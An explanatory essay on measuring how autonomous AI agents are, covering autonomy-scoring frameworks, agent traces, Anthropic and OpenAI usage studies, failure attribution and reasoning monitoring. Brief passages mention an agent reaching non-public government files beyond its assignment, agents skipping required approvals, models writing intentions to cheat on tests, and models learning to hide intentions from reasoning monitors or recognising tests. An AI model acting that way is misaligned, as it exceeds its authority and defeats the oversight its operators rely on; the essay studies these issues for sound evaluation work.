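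Some of this scoring is almost mechanical. AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never", and these values correspond to the three scores for human involvement. An inspector can read the setting in seconds, without running the agent and risking harm. The method also works early in development, and Cihon and colleagues hope to extend it to many more applications with AI assistance.

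Dream Team and GraphRAG_Ollama are harder to score because each has one sub-agent that involves a human and others that don't. The scoring guide puts mixed settings in the middle, but Dream Team's final score is at the higher end and GraphRAG_Ollama's is at the lower end. The human may be the main source of input in one and only a fallback in the other, which the setting alone doesn't show.

The first two attributes also measure how much an agent could affect, which is different from how independently it works. An agent that can run any code but asks permission before every step would score high for autonomy on actions and low on human involvement. Cihon and colleagues report the attributes separately, so readers can distinguish an agent's potential effects from its independence.

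### What a run can reveal

The same code can produce very different behaviour with different models. Szeider ran six models without a task in the same test software. One model sent the human operator an average of 0.7 messages per run, and another sent 8.3. Scoring autonomy from the software alone would have given both the same score.

A trace of a run also shows when an agent requests approval. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. A trace would show how much work each agent did between approvals. It can also show how an agent responds to a user's corrections and how its actions change what it does next.

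A run shows only how an agent behaves in the situations that arise in it. Reading the code can prove that an agent will never ask the user a question, if the code gives it no way to contact the user. A hundred runs without a question can't prove this, because the agent may not have met a situation that called for one.

Feng and colleagues propose assigning their autonomy levels through an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, it tries again with a user who can give approvals, then with one who can also give advice, and so on. The least user involvement it needs to reach that rate determines its level.

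This is only a proposed procedure, and it brings capability back into the measurement. An agent could fail the first round because it stopped to wait for approval or because the tasks were too hard. It would receive a lower autonomy level in both cases, although only stopping for approval is about autonomy.

### The Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment framework

Trumpler and colleagues measure autonomy by recording who contributes to each task. Five of the six components in their framework (state, goal, task, action and environment) are already part of the perception-reasoning-action loop. The sixth is *external interaction*, a contribution to a task by a person, another agent, a software service or an organisation. The four-step notation would treat such a contribution as just another observation, but Trumpler and colleagues separate it because an owner's message approving an order, unlike a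 sales figure, is evidence of how independent the agent is.

The task was chosen as the unit of measurement because a goal is too abstract to execute and because systems with very different software all carry out tasks. An observer can add up task results for one agent, a team of agents or a whole system.

External interactions take three forms, which differ in who owns the task, who has the authority to decide and who carries out the work.

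| Interaction | What happens | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Another party hands over a task, along with the decisions and the work, within set limits | The owner tells the agent to restock the shelf |
| Consultation | The agent does the work but asks for information, a preference or approval before continuing | The agent asks whether it may pay for faster delivery |
| Collaboration | The agent and another party share the task, the decisions and the work | The owner and the agent write a letter to the supplier together |

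The framework describes consultation in two ways that don't quite match. In one passage, the party that asks keeps overall responsibility for the decision, but in another, the party that answers keeps the authority to decide. The first description fits a request for information and the second fits a request for approval, but the framework counts both kinds of request the same way.

### Calculating the score

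The framework turns these records into two rates. The *initiative rate*, IR, is the share of tasks that the agent generated itself:

IR = N_I / N

N is the total number of executable tasks and N_I is the number the agent generated. The *consultation rate*, CR, is the share of tasks that required consultation:

CR = N_C / N

N_C counts tasks rather than questions, so a task about which the agent asks five times counts once. The *autonomy score*, AS, combines the two rates:

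AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

The weights w₁ and w₂ can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that users choose the weights to suit the setting, with more weight on consultation where safety or regulation matters most.

Suppose the shop agent carries out ten tasks in a week. The owner delegated two of them, and the agent generated the other eight. One of the ten needed consultation. IR is therefore 8/10 = 0.8, and CR is 1/10 = 0.1. With equal weights, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.85.

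Very different agents can receive the same score. A script that carries out ten delegated tasks without asking anything has an IR of 0 and a CR of 0, so it scores 0.5. An agent that generates all ten tasks but asks permission for each has an IR of 1 and a CR of 1, and also scores 0.5. Because the script shows no initiative while the agent has no freedom to act alone, anyone who reports the score should also report both rates.

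The initiative rate also does not measure who could stop the agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous only when nobody retains authority over its goals, wherever those goals came from. By this stricter definition, a shop agent that generates all its own tasks is not autonomous if the owner can still cancel them. Trumpler and colleagues instead measure who starts and settles each piece of work.

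### The beer distribution game

Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer distribution game, a simulation of a supply chain. Customers buy from a retailer, which orders from a wholesaler, which orders from a distributor, which orders from a factory. An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the goods take at least another two weeks to arrive. Each company pays €1 for every unit in stock and €2 for every unit it owes. The game lasts ten weeks.

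A language-model agent ran each company. It could place orders, ship goods, create and update tasks, and ask a simulated user about a task. That user was a simple function that always approved, so the researchers could count consultations without differences in the answers affecting what the agents did.

To vary autonomy, they wrote five prompts based on Feng and colleagues' levels. The prompt for level 1 put the user in charge of all decisions, and the one for level 5 told the agent to solve every problem without the user. In each run, they gave one company one of the five prompts and kept the other three companies at level 3. They ran each of the 20 combinations of company and prompt 12 times, for a total of 240 runs.

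The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.83. The table shows how each company's cost changed with its autonomy score. The slope is the estimated change in cost if the score rose from 0 to 1.

| Company | Mean cost | Slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308.49 | −€195.64 | 0.167 |
| Distributor | €211.24 | −€211.14 | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | €190.15 | +€60.04 | 0.573 |
| Retailer | €157.11 | +€68.45 | 0.018 |

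Two slopes are significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. A score 0.1 higher was associated with a cost about €21 lower for the distributor and €7 higher for the retailer. Neither slope is significant at 0.0125, a stricter threshold commonly used to account for running four tests.

A combined analysis of all the runs gives somewhat better support for a pattern along the chain, with the slope rising by about €110 with each step towards the customer (p = 0.015). Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy helps companies near the factory and harms those near the customer. They suggest that companies far from the customer face more uncertainty and gain more from proactive decisions, while those close to the customer may benefit from tighter human oversight.

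The experiment can't support the claim about oversight, because the simulated user never rejected a request or offered advice, so no human judgement improved any decision. If the retailer did better at lower autonomy, something else must have caused it, perhaps the prompt's effect on the agent's own choices.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. The study set the prompts, but its analysis compares costs with the scores the agents then produced. A company in trouble may have higher costs and also create more tasks, which would link cost and autonomy even if autonomy had no effect. Comparing costs across the five prompts would avoid this problem.

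Trumpler and colleagues also take the weak overall link between score and cost as a sign that autonomy is independent of capability. That distinction is sensible, but this experiment barely tests it, because they don't report varying the language model. A better test would run weaker and stronger models under the same prompts and check whether performance changed while the score stayed the same.

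If the score measures autonomy, the level 1 prompt should produce clearly lower scores than the level 5 prompt. Trumpler and colleagues don't report the average score for each prompt, and most scores fell near the top of the range. They acknowledge that prompts may not control autonomy reliably and that the narrow spread of scores suggests limited sensitivity. They also don't name the model or the weights they used, which makes the scores hard to reproduce.

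### How task size changes the score

The score depends on how finely the agent divides its work. Suppose the shop agent does the same work but records its part as two large tasks instead of eight small ones. With the owner's two tasks, the total is four, one of which still needs consultation. IR falls to 0.5, CR rises to 0.25, and the score falls from 0.85 to 0.625.

| Tasks recorded | Delegated | Generated by the agent | Needing consultation | IR | CR | Score |
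|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 2 | 38 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.96 |

Splitting a goal into finer tasks raises both parts of the score, because the total number of tasks grows while the numbers of delegated tasks and consultations stay the same. Models and decomposition methods differ in how finely they split a goal, so two agents' scores may differ only because one agent lists more tasks.

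This could have affected the beer game considerably. Each agent's task list began with three standing goals that it could not delete, and the user never added any tasks. If those three goals count as delegated tasks, an agent that creates 3 more has an IR of 0.5, one that creates 12 has 0.8 and one that creates 27 has 0.9. The initiative rate would then measure only the length of the agent's list. If the three don't count, the agent generated every task and IR is always 1. This second reading can't be right if the weights are equal, because every score would then be at least 0.5, and the lowest was 0.33.

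Trumpler and colleagues say that tasks allow consistent comparisons between different systems, but they give no rule for how large a task should be. One repair is to compare each agent's task list with a reference list. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, include a granularity score for this purpose:

GS = 1 − |agent steps − reference steps| / max(agent steps, reference steps)

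The proposed pass mark is 0.75. If the reference list has ten tasks, a four-task list scores 0.4 and fails, while lists of 8 to 13 tasks pass. In the shop example, this would keep the autonomy score between about 0.81 and 0.88. That range is narrow enough for rough comparisons, but someone has to write the reference list, and open-ended work may have several equally good ones.

Another fix is to count steps in the trace, which doesn't depend on how the agent labels its work. Lassiter and Bent also list human interventions per step. An agent that makes 20 clicks and needs approval for each has a rate of 1, while one that needs approval after every ten clicks has a rate of 0.1. This captures the difference that Cihon and colleagues asked about. But steps vary in size too, since one agent may write a single program to do what another does with 50 clicks.

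### Trivial and consequential tasks

Every task has equal weight in the score. Suppose one shop agent asks about the wording of an email but signs a year-long contract without asking, and another does the reverse. Both get the same score, though most owners would consider the first far more independent.

The weights w₁ and w₂ don't solve this problem. A user can set them to decide how much initiative matters compared with consultation, but every consultation still counts the same.

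A simple fix is to leave out trivial tasks. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with agents for chemical research, divides the number of mandatory human approvals by the number of consequential decisions in a workflow. If a workflow has five such decisions and requires a person to approve two of them, the rate is 0.4, however many minor tasks it also includes. The rate counts only required approvals, so it would miss questions the agent chooses to ask.

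Weighting each task by its possible harm would keep every task in the calculation. Lassiter and Bent list weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity, which researchers devised to score rule violations. Suppose the shop agent has nine low-severity tasks and one high-severity task, for a total weight of 3.25. If it asks only about the high-severity task, its weighted consultation rate is 1/3.25 ≈ 0.31. If it asks only about one low-severity task, the rate is 0.25/3.25 ≈ 0.08. The unweighted rate is 0.1 in both cases. It is difficult to judge how severe each task is before anything goes wrong, and the agent shouldn't make that judgment itself.

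Consultations also differ in whether the agent needs them. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) has a language model read the record of each run and score the agent's autonomy from 1 to 5. The scoring instructions don't penalise essential questions, such as a request for a value that only the user knows. Trumpler and colleagues' formula lowers the score equally for essential and needless questions.

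The framework's approach is reasonable for measuring independence, since an agent that can't continue without an answer depends on the user. But an owner who tries to raise the score could discourage useful questions. Recording whether each question was necessary would help avoid this, although it would bring back some of the judgement the framework was meant to remove.

### Tasks the agent doesn't record

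The formula counts only recorded tasks. In the beer game, the tools for placing an order and creating a task were separate, and nothing in their description required an agent to create a task before ordering.

Missing records can make an agent look less independent than it is. Suppose the shop agent also generated and completed five tasks without recording them or asking anyone. The full record would contain 15 tasks, 13 of them generated by the agent and one needing consultation, which would raise the score from 0.85 to 0.90.

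Trumpler and colleagues reply that software can record task interactions automatically and that developers should build the measurement into the running system. Automatic logging makes consultations easy to count because each one is a tool call, but it doesn't reveal tasks that exist only in the model's reasoning or tasks that the agent never stated.

The fix is to compare the task list with the trace. The harness could reject any order that doesn't refer to a recorded task, or an observer could later flag orders without one. This would work well for actions that change the environment, but less well for reading and planning, where it is often unclear which task a step belongs to.

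### Work that the agent shares

Collaboration is one of the framework's three interactions, but it doesn't appear in the formula. If the owner helps with four of the shop agent's ten tasks, the score stays at 0.85 as long as the agent created the same number of tasks and asked no further questions.

The beer game couldn't reveal this gap because it gave agents no way to collaborate. The level 2 prompt told the agent to plan and carry out decisions with the user, but the user could only approve or reject requests. Trumpler and colleagues acknowledge that they left collaboration out of the score and propose adding it in future work.

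One way to do so would be to add a third term, equal to one minus the share of tasks that the agent carried out jointly. With four joint tasks out of ten and equal weights, the shop agent would score (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.77. An observer would first have to decide how much help makes a task joint. Correcting one word of a letter probably shouldn't count, while writing half of it should.

### Comparing autonomy with permission

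A high score doesn't show whether the agent had permission to act alone. The OpenAI agent that reached non-public government files while gathering medical data may have worked very independently, but it went beyond its assignment. In the formula, an agent that skips a required approval gets the same lower consultation rate, and so the same higher score, as an agent whose owner has dropped the requirement.

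An organisation can separate the two cases by comparing the measurements with the authority it has granted. ExxonMobil's data-repair system, for example, needs a person's approval for consequential actions. If it started ten such repairs and the trace showed approval for only seven, it would have exceeded its authority three times. If the system had also completed hundreds of routine tasks, the overall autonomy score might barely change, so the company would need to count these approvals separately.

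## What do records of agents in use show, and what do they leave out?

A company has to look at its agent's trace to find out whether the agent has exceeded its authority. Model developers study such records in much larger numbers to learn how people use agents.

### What a trace contains

Many companies record traces in a format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for monitoring software. The basic entry is a *span*, which records the start and end times of one operation and the larger operation it belonged to. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the span for a single call to a model, which either returns a response or requests a tool call. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for whole agents.

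The conventions list nine standard operations. Three generate text or other content with a model. The other six execute a tool, retrieve stored information, convert text into numbers for search, create an agent, invoke an agent and invoke a workflow. None covers forming a goal, making a plan or changing one.

OpenTelemetry marks the most informative text, the model's instructions and the chat history it received, as "opt-in", so a developer has to choose to record it. Without that text, a trace can show that the shop agent called a model at nine o'clock and used 4,000 tokens of input, but not what the input contained. Leaving the text out protects customers' data and saves storage, but it removes most of the evidence about goals.

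The agent conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, every release from version 1.37 to version 1.41 changed the conventions for generative AI. Version 1.41 added the workflow operation and separated agents that run as a remote service from those that run inside the developer's own software. In August 2026, the monitoring company OpenObserve still advised developers to treat the agent fields as provisional. Existing recording tools should keep using their old version of the conventions by default, so two traces of the same agent can use different names for the same information.

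### Rebuilding a run from its entries

An observer can rebuild a run from these entries as follows.

1. Collect every span with the same conversation identifier. Honeycomb, another monitoring company, requires this identifier on all of an agent's spans for its timeline.
2. Place each model call and tool call under the agent that made it, and sort them by start time.
3. Match each tool call the model requested with the span for its execution, then find the result in the input to the next model call.
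4. Divide the run into turns wherever a person sent a message. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* rebuilds turns from Claude Code's OpenTelemetry data in this way and then groups them into sessions.

The table shows an invented trace of the shop agent's third week, assuming that the owner chose to record the text.

| Entry | Content | Part of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent invoked | "Serve every customer without excess stock" | Goal from the owner |
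| Model call | Requests last week's sales | Choice of action |
| Tool call | 12 units sold | Action and observation |
| Model call | Requests an order for 21 units | Choice of action |
| Tool call | Order accepted | Action and observation |
| Model call | Requests an email to the supplier | Choice of action |
| Tool call | Email sent, asking for an earlier delivery | Action and observation |

The agent sent that email to clear the four units it owed to customers, but no entry in the trace records this sub-goal. An observer could guess it from the email, although an agent whose only goal was to refill the shelf quickly might have sent the same one. If the agent had written "hurry the delivery for waiting customers" in a task list, the trace would contain direct evidence of the sub-goal.

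Changes of plan are also hard to identify. Suppose one supplier refuses an order and the agent places it with another. The agent may have revised its plan after the refusal, or it may have planned from the start to try the second supplier if the first refused, as an agent following ReAcTree's fallback rule would. The tool calls and their order would be the same in both cases.

The agent's state is only partly visible. The input to each model call shows what the model could have taken into account, but not what it used. An observer has to read the input to the particular call, because the full trace keeps text that the harness has since replaced with a summary. Someone who reads the trace from the beginning could easily assume that the agent still had an instruction it had lost 50 steps earlier.

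### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two kinds of records. The first is sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers use to connect their own software to the model. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying records, so they had Claude classify them and checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

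The researchers measured the length of each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

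Turn length is an imperfect proxy for autonomy because many other things affect it. Anthropic's Fast Mode generates text 2.5 times as quickly, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would shrink to 18 minutes without making the agent any less autonomous. Sub-agents working in parallel also shorten turns, while harder tasks lengthen them. A turn can also be long because the agent is stuck. In 17% of the cases where people interrupted Claude Code, they did so because it was slow, hanging or doing too much.

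The mix of users can also affect how long turns last. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests two reasons. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Neither is a change in how independently the agent could work.

Anthropic also argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It points out that the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. This evidence is fairly weak, because users switching gradually to each new model would also produce smooth growth. Anthropic also compares turn length with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two are not directly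 comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while turn length is the time the agent ran.

Records from Anthropic's staff support the claim better. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these users worked for the company that makes the agent, and Claude judged which tasks were hard and which succeeded.

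### Approvals, interruptions and questions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

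Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that new users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

The people who reached 750 sessions were also unusually heavy users. The approval data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. They may have preferred auto-approval from the beginning. A study would have to follow the same users over time to show that experience changes their habits.

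Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap grew as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To give missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
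| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of these stops are consultations, and some, such as requests for a password, are essential. But when an agent offers a choice of approaches, it could often have picked one itself, so this kind of stop depends more on how its developers trained it. The records also don't show whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments. Anthropic warns that some questions may have been unnecessary and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before acting, may have affected the results.

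Interruptions also happen for different reasons. A person may interrupt an agent because it has already helped enough, so counting every interruption as a failure would overstate how often the agent went wrong.

### Tool calls without their runs

The API sample covers thousands of customers and many kinds of agent, but it consists of separate tool calls, and Anthropic cannot reliably link the requests from one run. Each request can contain everything the model needs, as in Codex, while the customer's harness keeps track of which requests belong together. Even if the customer records a conversation identifier in its traces, the model's developer may never receive it. Matching requests with overlapping histories might recover some runs, but it would work poorly once a summary had replaced the history or the work had passed to a sub-agent.

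Claude therefore had to judge each call from its immediate context, including the system prompt and the conversation so far. It estimated that 73% of calls involved a human in some way and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, though that is about 8,000 calls in the sample.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates an online forum receives text written by people, which Claude could mistake for human involvement even though none of them is supervising the agent.

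The bound applies only to human involvement that Claude could see in the call. A customer might have an employee review every result after the agent finishes, and the call would not show it. So the true share of calls with any human oversight could be higher than 73%, even though Claude's errors mostly raise the estimate.

The figure is also a share of calls, not of agents. Suppose nine agents make ten calls each, all with a person involved, and a tenth agent makes 300 calls alone. A person is involved with 90% of the agents but only 23% of the calls. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that edit the same files repeatedly. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample.

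Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

Claude also rated each call for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings for groups of similar calls. Automated checks of whether a system was working properly scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Some of the groups rated riskiest were probably safety tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether an agent's financial trades had taken place. The ratings are more useful for comparing groups than as absolute measurements.

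### Who makes the decisions

The length of a turn doesn't show who decided what to do. An agent may spend 45 minutes carrying out a user's detailed plan, or it may choose the whole approach itself in a turn that lasts 45 seconds. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined who makes these decisions more directly, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

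A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

Claude's 30% share of planning decisions resembles the initiative rate in Trumpler and colleagues' score, but it doesn't depend on whether the agent keeps a task list. The share does vary with which decisions the classifier labels as meaningful. For example, this study counts choosing a programming language as execution, although it is among the most important choices in some projects.

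The study also found that Claude took around ten actions on average after each user message, and sometimes more than 100. It took about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Claude thus tended to do more work between messages when it had more control over the plan.

The user's knowledge of the task also mattered. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task from what they wrote, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert when writing a script for accounts. Each message led to about five actions and 600 words of output in typical novice sessions, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. The same product worked more independently for experts than for novices, a difference that can't be seen in its code alone.

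Expert sessions also succeeded more often. A session counted as a verified success if it met the user's aim and contained firm evidence of this, such as passing tests or a saved code change that matched the work. Novice sessions reached this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. These rates compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and other factors. But the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcript, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

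The study covers only interactive sessions, which is its main gap as a measure of autonomy. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. An agent that runs overnight on a schedule probably receives much less human input than one with a user at the keyboard, so the study's averages can't represent Claude Code as a whole.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often coding agents succeeded at tasks from its research staff and how often they needed human help. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis covered only tasks whose outcome it could establish. The report groups tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one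 human intervention.

OpenAI's follow-up *Research acceleration* report, from November, gives the rates at which agents finished tasks on their own.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These are OpenAI's estimates from internal measurements of its own agents, and no outside group has confirmed them. If the classifier worked as it did in September, the rates also leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Open-ended research may be especially likely to be left out, because nobody can quickly judge whether a result is good.

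The rates varied by type of work. Agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one and 25% for writing code for running models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

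A change in the mix of tasks could therefore raise the overall rate without any improvement in the agents. Suppose researchers gave agents only monitoring tasks (79%) and code for running models (25%). If monitoring made up a fifth of the work, the overall rate would be 0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% ≈ 36%. If it rose to half, the rate would be 52%. OpenAI warned that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Comparing the same set of tasks in March and October would remove this effect.

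A lack of intervention is also weaker evidence than a good result. TechRadar notes that assignments that appear complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. If the classifier misses such a mistake, the task counts as an independent success.

### Finding the step that went wrong

When a run fails, a developer can look for the cause in the trace, but the failure may become visible long after the mistake behind it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the step at which a failure, such as a wrong final answer, can be observed from the *decisive* step. A step is a candidate for the decisive step if correcting its action and letting the run continue from there would have turned failure into success.

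Several steps in one run can pass this test. *DCFA* (2026) treats the earliest as the decisive error because it is the most useful place to make a repair. The paper contrasts this approach with TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark for finding every error in a trace. A complete list is useful for improving an agent in general, but it includes mistakes that the agent later corrected and that did not affect the result.

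*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead traces a failure to the earliest point at which it becomes inevitable, taking each component's role into account. Suppose one agent invents a supplier's price and a price-checking agent approves it two steps later. Under DCFA's definition, the first agent is responsible, because correcting the invented price would have prevented the failure. The run was still recoverable until the check failed, so the checker is responsible under Chen and colleagues' rule, though a developer might reasonably want to fix both agents.

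Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three systems, two with several agents and one with a single agent. Experts independently labelled the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that can be read like Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. The experts then discussed the uncertain cases and agreed on a label for each. Careful readers with complete traces can therefore disagree about where a run went wrong, which limits how well any automatic method can score.

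The table shows how often five methods based on language models matched the experts' final labels when the methods also had the correct answer to the agent's task.

| Method | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Read one step at a time | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Repeatedly choose half of the trace | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Search the trace as an agent | 65.9% | 30.3% |
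| Search the trace and re-run parts of it | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Repeated halving probably did badly because one wrong choice discards the decisive step for good. In a trace of 64 steps, the method has to choose the correct half six times. If each choice were right 70% of the time, it would find the step in about 12% of cases (0.7⁶).

Re-running parts of the trace is the most direct way to check a suspected cause, but it added little. Based on the rates for each system, re-running found the right step in about 73 of the 220 runs, compared with 67 for the agent that only searched the trace. When the search-only agent wasn't given the correct answer to the task, it found the right step 26.1% of the time. That condition is closer to what a developer faces when an agent fails at a task nobody else has solved.

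Recording the input to each step made a larger difference. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the description of the system, step accuracy for the agent that searched the trace fell from 30% to 17%. They criticise Who&When, the benchmark that *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced in 2025, for providing only the agents' outputs. By their analysis, developers couldn't reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of its 184 failures, so low scores on the benchmark come partly from missing evidence. A developer who leaves OpenTelemetry's opt-in message fields switched off would have the same problem.

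The stronger models in their comparison included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. However, *DCFA* reports that existing methods get worse as traces grow, and *CoLFA* (November 2026) points out that the time order of entries doesn't readily show which steps depended on earlier ones. If the shop agent reads a price at step 5 and uses it at step 60, the 54 entries in between may have nothing to do with the mistake.

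Reading traces by hand is more flexible but very slow. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, concludes that it doesn't scale as traces get longer. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, for example, researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and six days to answer them. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers then spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, which took people who understood the research. They found that the agents had dropped their most ambitious research goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.

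### What written reasoning reveals about goals

Many language models write out reasoning before they act, and this text is often the most direct evidence in a trace of the agent's goal. The shop agent might write that it is emailing the supplier because customers are waiting, which would settle the question its tool calls left open. An agent may also write that it has given up on an approach or decided to skip a check.

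By 2026, researchers broadly agreed that written reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence of why a model acts. Models have sometimes written that they intended to cheat on a test, and people or monitoring software that read such reasoning can catch behaviour that is hard to recognise from actions alone. But in other experiments, models used a hint in their prompt to reach an answer and never mentioned it in their reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore more reliable for showing that a model had a goal than for ruling one out.

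The reliability of the text also depends on the task and on the model's training. Reasoning tends to be more informative when a problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps, because the model then has to use what it writes. If developers penalise a model for writing about bad intentions, it can learn to leave them out while behaving the same way. Even ordinary training can reduce what a model writes. This seems to have happened with Paglieri and colleagues' agent, which wrote down less of its planning without playing much worse. In its September report, OpenAI warned that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

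An observer may not have the model's full reasoning, because some providers return only a summary of it. The OpenTelemetry conventions have included a count of reasoning tokens since version 1.41, but the count shows only how much reasoning the model wrote.

One way to test a stated goal is to change the situation and see whether the agent acts as it would if it had that goal. Suppose the shop agent writes that it chose a supplier because that supplier was the cheapest. The owner could simulate the same week with that supplier's price raised above the others. If the agent still chose it in most runs, price was probably not the main reason. The owner would need several runs because a model can choose differently each time, and the simulation has to be realistic enough that the agent doesn't treat it as a test.
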